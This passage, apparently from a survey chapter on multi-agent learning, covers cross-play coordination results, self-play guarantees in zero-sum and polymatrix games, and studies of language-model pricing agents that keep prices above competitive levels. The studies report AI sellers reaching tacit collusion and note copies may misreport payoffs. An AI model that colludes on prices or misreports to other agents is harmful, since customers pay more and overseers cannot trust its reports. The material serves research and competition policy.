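Separate companies would also write their own code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of such differences in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Wolski and colleagues trained 22 versions of Other-Play, varying details such as the network architecture and the learning-rate schedule, and discarded the 11 that did badly even in self-play. Agents from separate runs of the same version scored an average of 4.89 together, and agents from different versions scored 4.85, so these details made no measurable difference. But Wolski and colleagues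 assume that the designers have already agreed to use Other-Play.

More recent results weaken that requirement. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had language models write programs to play cooperative games. Each model was instructed to make its program work well with independently written partners. It spent up to two hours revising the program and tested the program only against itself. The finished programs were fixed but could respond to a partner's moves.

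These programs lost far less in cross-play. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, agents from ordinary self-play averaged 145 with their training partners and −81 with agents from other runs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 in self-play and 172 in cross-play. In Yokai, programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.5 and 7.3. Programs by different models also worked well together, especially those by the most capable models. The models may have benefited from shared knowledge from training, but memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation because Astra could not name any of the six kitchens in the benchmark.

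The results in Hanabi were more mixed. Fable's programs averaged 20.55 in self-play and 19.50 in cross-play, while the best specialised method scored above 24 in both. But with a bot that follows human players' conventions, that method's agents averaged only 4.41, while Fable's programs averaged 14.87, and 20.25 after the model read a description of the conventions.

The results depended on the instructions as well as the models' abilities. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest score in self-play, more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. A deployer should therefore test cross-play directly. In all these games the players share one score, so the tests don't show how the agents would cope with strangers whose interests conflict with theirs.

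### Games in which strangers do little harm

In two-player zero-sum games, a good result in self-play does carry over to strangers. Let $x^*$ and $y^*$ be the two players' strategies in a Nash equilibrium, and let $v$ be the first player's payoff. Since $y^*$ is a best response, it makes the first player's payoff as low as possible against $x^*$. For any other strategy $y$ the opponent might use,

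$$u(x^*,y)\;\ge\;u(x^*,y^*)=v$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, an unfamiliar opponent who departs from the equilibrium either helps the player who keeps to it or makes no difference. Agents from separate training runs that reached different equilibria can also play each other without either doing worse, because every equilibrium has the same value.

This remains approximately true if the agents have learned only approximately. If the two players' average regrets are $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, each player's average strategy falls short of the value of the game by at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ against any opponent. After 10,000 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors between copies of multiplicative weights, each regret is at most about 0.04, so the average strategy loses at most about 0.08 per round in expectation. The guarantee does not cover the strategy a copy plays in the last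 round.

With three players, the same reasoning can fail. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example in which player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack the other. In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes, players 1 and 2 attack each other, and everyone gets 0. If only player 1 switched to attacking player 0, it would gain $\beta$ from player 0 but lose $\beta$ to player 2. But if both switched, each would gain $\beta$ and player 0 would lose $2\beta$.

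This is a polymatrix game, which means that it consists of separate two-player games. Each player chooses one action, uses it in all of its two-player games, and adds up the payoffs. In the example, each two-player game is zero-sum. Player 0 is vulnerable because the players' strategies, though an equilibrium of the whole game, are not an equilibrium of every two-player game. Player 1 could gain $\beta$ by attacking if it were playing only against player 0.

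MacQueen and Wright turn this into a bound for other games. Suppose that every payoff in a game with $n$ players is within $\delta$ of the payoff in some polymatrix game made up of zero-sum pairs (or pairs whose payoffs sum to another constant). Suppose also that, whenever players are in an approximate equilibrium of that polymatrix game, nobody can gain more than $\gamma$ by deviating within any one pair. Then a player who learned its strategy in self-play with a no-regret algorithm can lose at most

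$$(n-1)\gamma+2\delta$$

when it faces strangers instead of its training partners. The reason is that each opponent can cost the player at most $\gamma$ in their two-player game, and the approximation adds at most $2\delta$. In the example, $\delta$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is $\beta$, which gives the loss of $2\beta$.

In a small three-player version of poker, strategies from self-play gave average values of 0.004 for $\gamma$ and 0.009 for $\delta$, which imply a loss of at most about 0.026. The bounds were about 2.5 times the largest losses that MacQueen and Wright observed. These figures apply only to opponents that had also learned by self-play. Both $\gamma$ and $\delta$ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, where self-play leads to incompatible conventions. A deployer has to know the payoffs to calculate either value.

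### When the game is unknown

Many guarantees assume that the players know the game before they start. The table shows the payoff information that several algorithms from earlier sections require.

| Algorithm | Payoff information it needs |
|---|---|
| AWESOME, MetaStrategy, Manipulator, LAFF | All players' payoffs, before play |
| UCRG, Foolproof Cooperative Learning, Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm | All players' payoffs, after each round |
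| Multiplicative weights | What each of its own actions would have earned, after each round |
| S-algorithm | Its own payoff, after each round |

Algorithms that need less information generally have weaker guarantees. Multiplicative weights, for example, guarantees low external regret, but players can have low external regret even if they defect against each other forever.

Copies can make up for some missing knowledge by exploring together. If $n$ players have $k$ actions each, they can follow a shared schedule that covers every outcome in $k^n$ rounds. Two players with ten actions each would need 100 rounds, whereas players choosing at random would need about 519 on average. But the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of players, so ten players with three actions each would need 59,049 rounds, and many times more if payoffs varied by chance. A stranger who ignores the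 schedule may also prevent some outcomes from occurring.

Joint exploration reveals the other players' payoffs only if the copies can see or report them. Copies that know a two-player game is symmetric don't need to do either, because each can infer the other's payoff from what it received itself when their actions were swapped. In other games, a copy that can't see the others' payoffs has to trust their reports, and copies that work for rival users may have a reason to misreport.

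Missing information can greatly slow learning. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulated two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper one wins all the customers. Some learners knew how profits depended on prices and saw the rival's price, so they could calculate what any other price would have earned. When both sellers had this information, prices settled at a competitive level within 10,000 rounds. When neither did, prices took a median of 600,000 rounds to settle, which would be more than 1,600 years for two shops that changed their prices once a day.

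The game may also change after the copies have explored it. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiments, server A recovered while its status report still listed it as unavailable. Agents that had not been told recovery was possible never tried A in 1,152 decisions. When agents received a short description of how the server might recover and a more detailed status report, 99 per cent of the Haiku agents tried A in the same round and overloaded it. Their groups completed an average of only 6.1 of the 8 possible jobs. Among the Luna agents, 58 per cent tried A, and their groups completed an average of 7.5 jobs. Copies that respond identically to the same information can therefore explore far too little or far too much.

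### Who gains when copies cooperate

People outside the game may not want the copies to do well. Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are two shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Mutual cooperation is Pareto efficient for the shops, but the payoffs don't include the customers' losses because customers are not players. An algorithm with a better guarantee for copies would then make customers worse off.

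Economists have studied this possibility in pricing algorithms. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes autonomous algorithmic collusion as algorithms reaching prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude. In a 2020 experiment, Emilio Calvano and coauthors found that Q-learning programs learned to charge such prices. If one program cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then returned to the high price, much as players do when they punish a defection and then forgive it.

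*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this depends on the sellers being alike. The main sellers ran the language model DeepSeek-R1, with instructions to maximise profits over a long or a short period. The model's parameters were fixed, but the sellers could respond to the results of earlier rounds. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

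| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two patient copies | 22% |
| Two patient sellers running models of different sizes | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted seller | 10% |
| One patient seller and one Q-learning program that kept adapting | 8% |
| Two sellers with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Three patient copies | 36% |
| Five patient copies | 3% |

Differences in patience, data or type of algorithm lowered prices, but a difference in model size hardly did, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Being copies was not enough to keep prices high, since five copies competed almost normally. Keppo and colleagues also cite field evidence from Assad and coauthors (2024) that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them.

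How a company sets up its pricing program can matter as much as which program it uses. Bichler and colleagues measure prices on a scale where 0 is the production cost and 1 is the highest allowed price. Two copies of UCB, a learning algorithm that favours prices with high or uncertain estimated profits, stayed at 0.93, while most other standard learners ended up close to 0. This may be because UCB is deterministic apart from ties. Copies that always choose the same price as each other split the market, so neither collects data on how much it could gain by undercutting the other.

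Language-model sellers competing against copies of themselves kept prices high when they set a price every round and saw the full history of both sellers' prices. When they worked from summaries of their own profits and changed their strategy only every 25 rounds, prices fell towards the competitive level.

In *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2024) study a family of learning rules, including a form of gradient ascent, in repeated games where players see each other's actions. They prove that these rules can lead to any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player at least its security value, depending on the players' starting strategies. A regulator therefore can't tell whether sellers will compete or collude just from knowing that they all learn this way.

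The evidence on pricing also complicates the premise that the other players will be copies, because customers may be better off if sellers use different algorithms. Keppo and colleagues suggest that competition policy could encourage this. Hu and colleagues imagine self-driving cars from several manufacturers meeting in unfamiliar situations. The same policy could cause accidents on the road, where both passengers and bystanders want the cars to coordinate.
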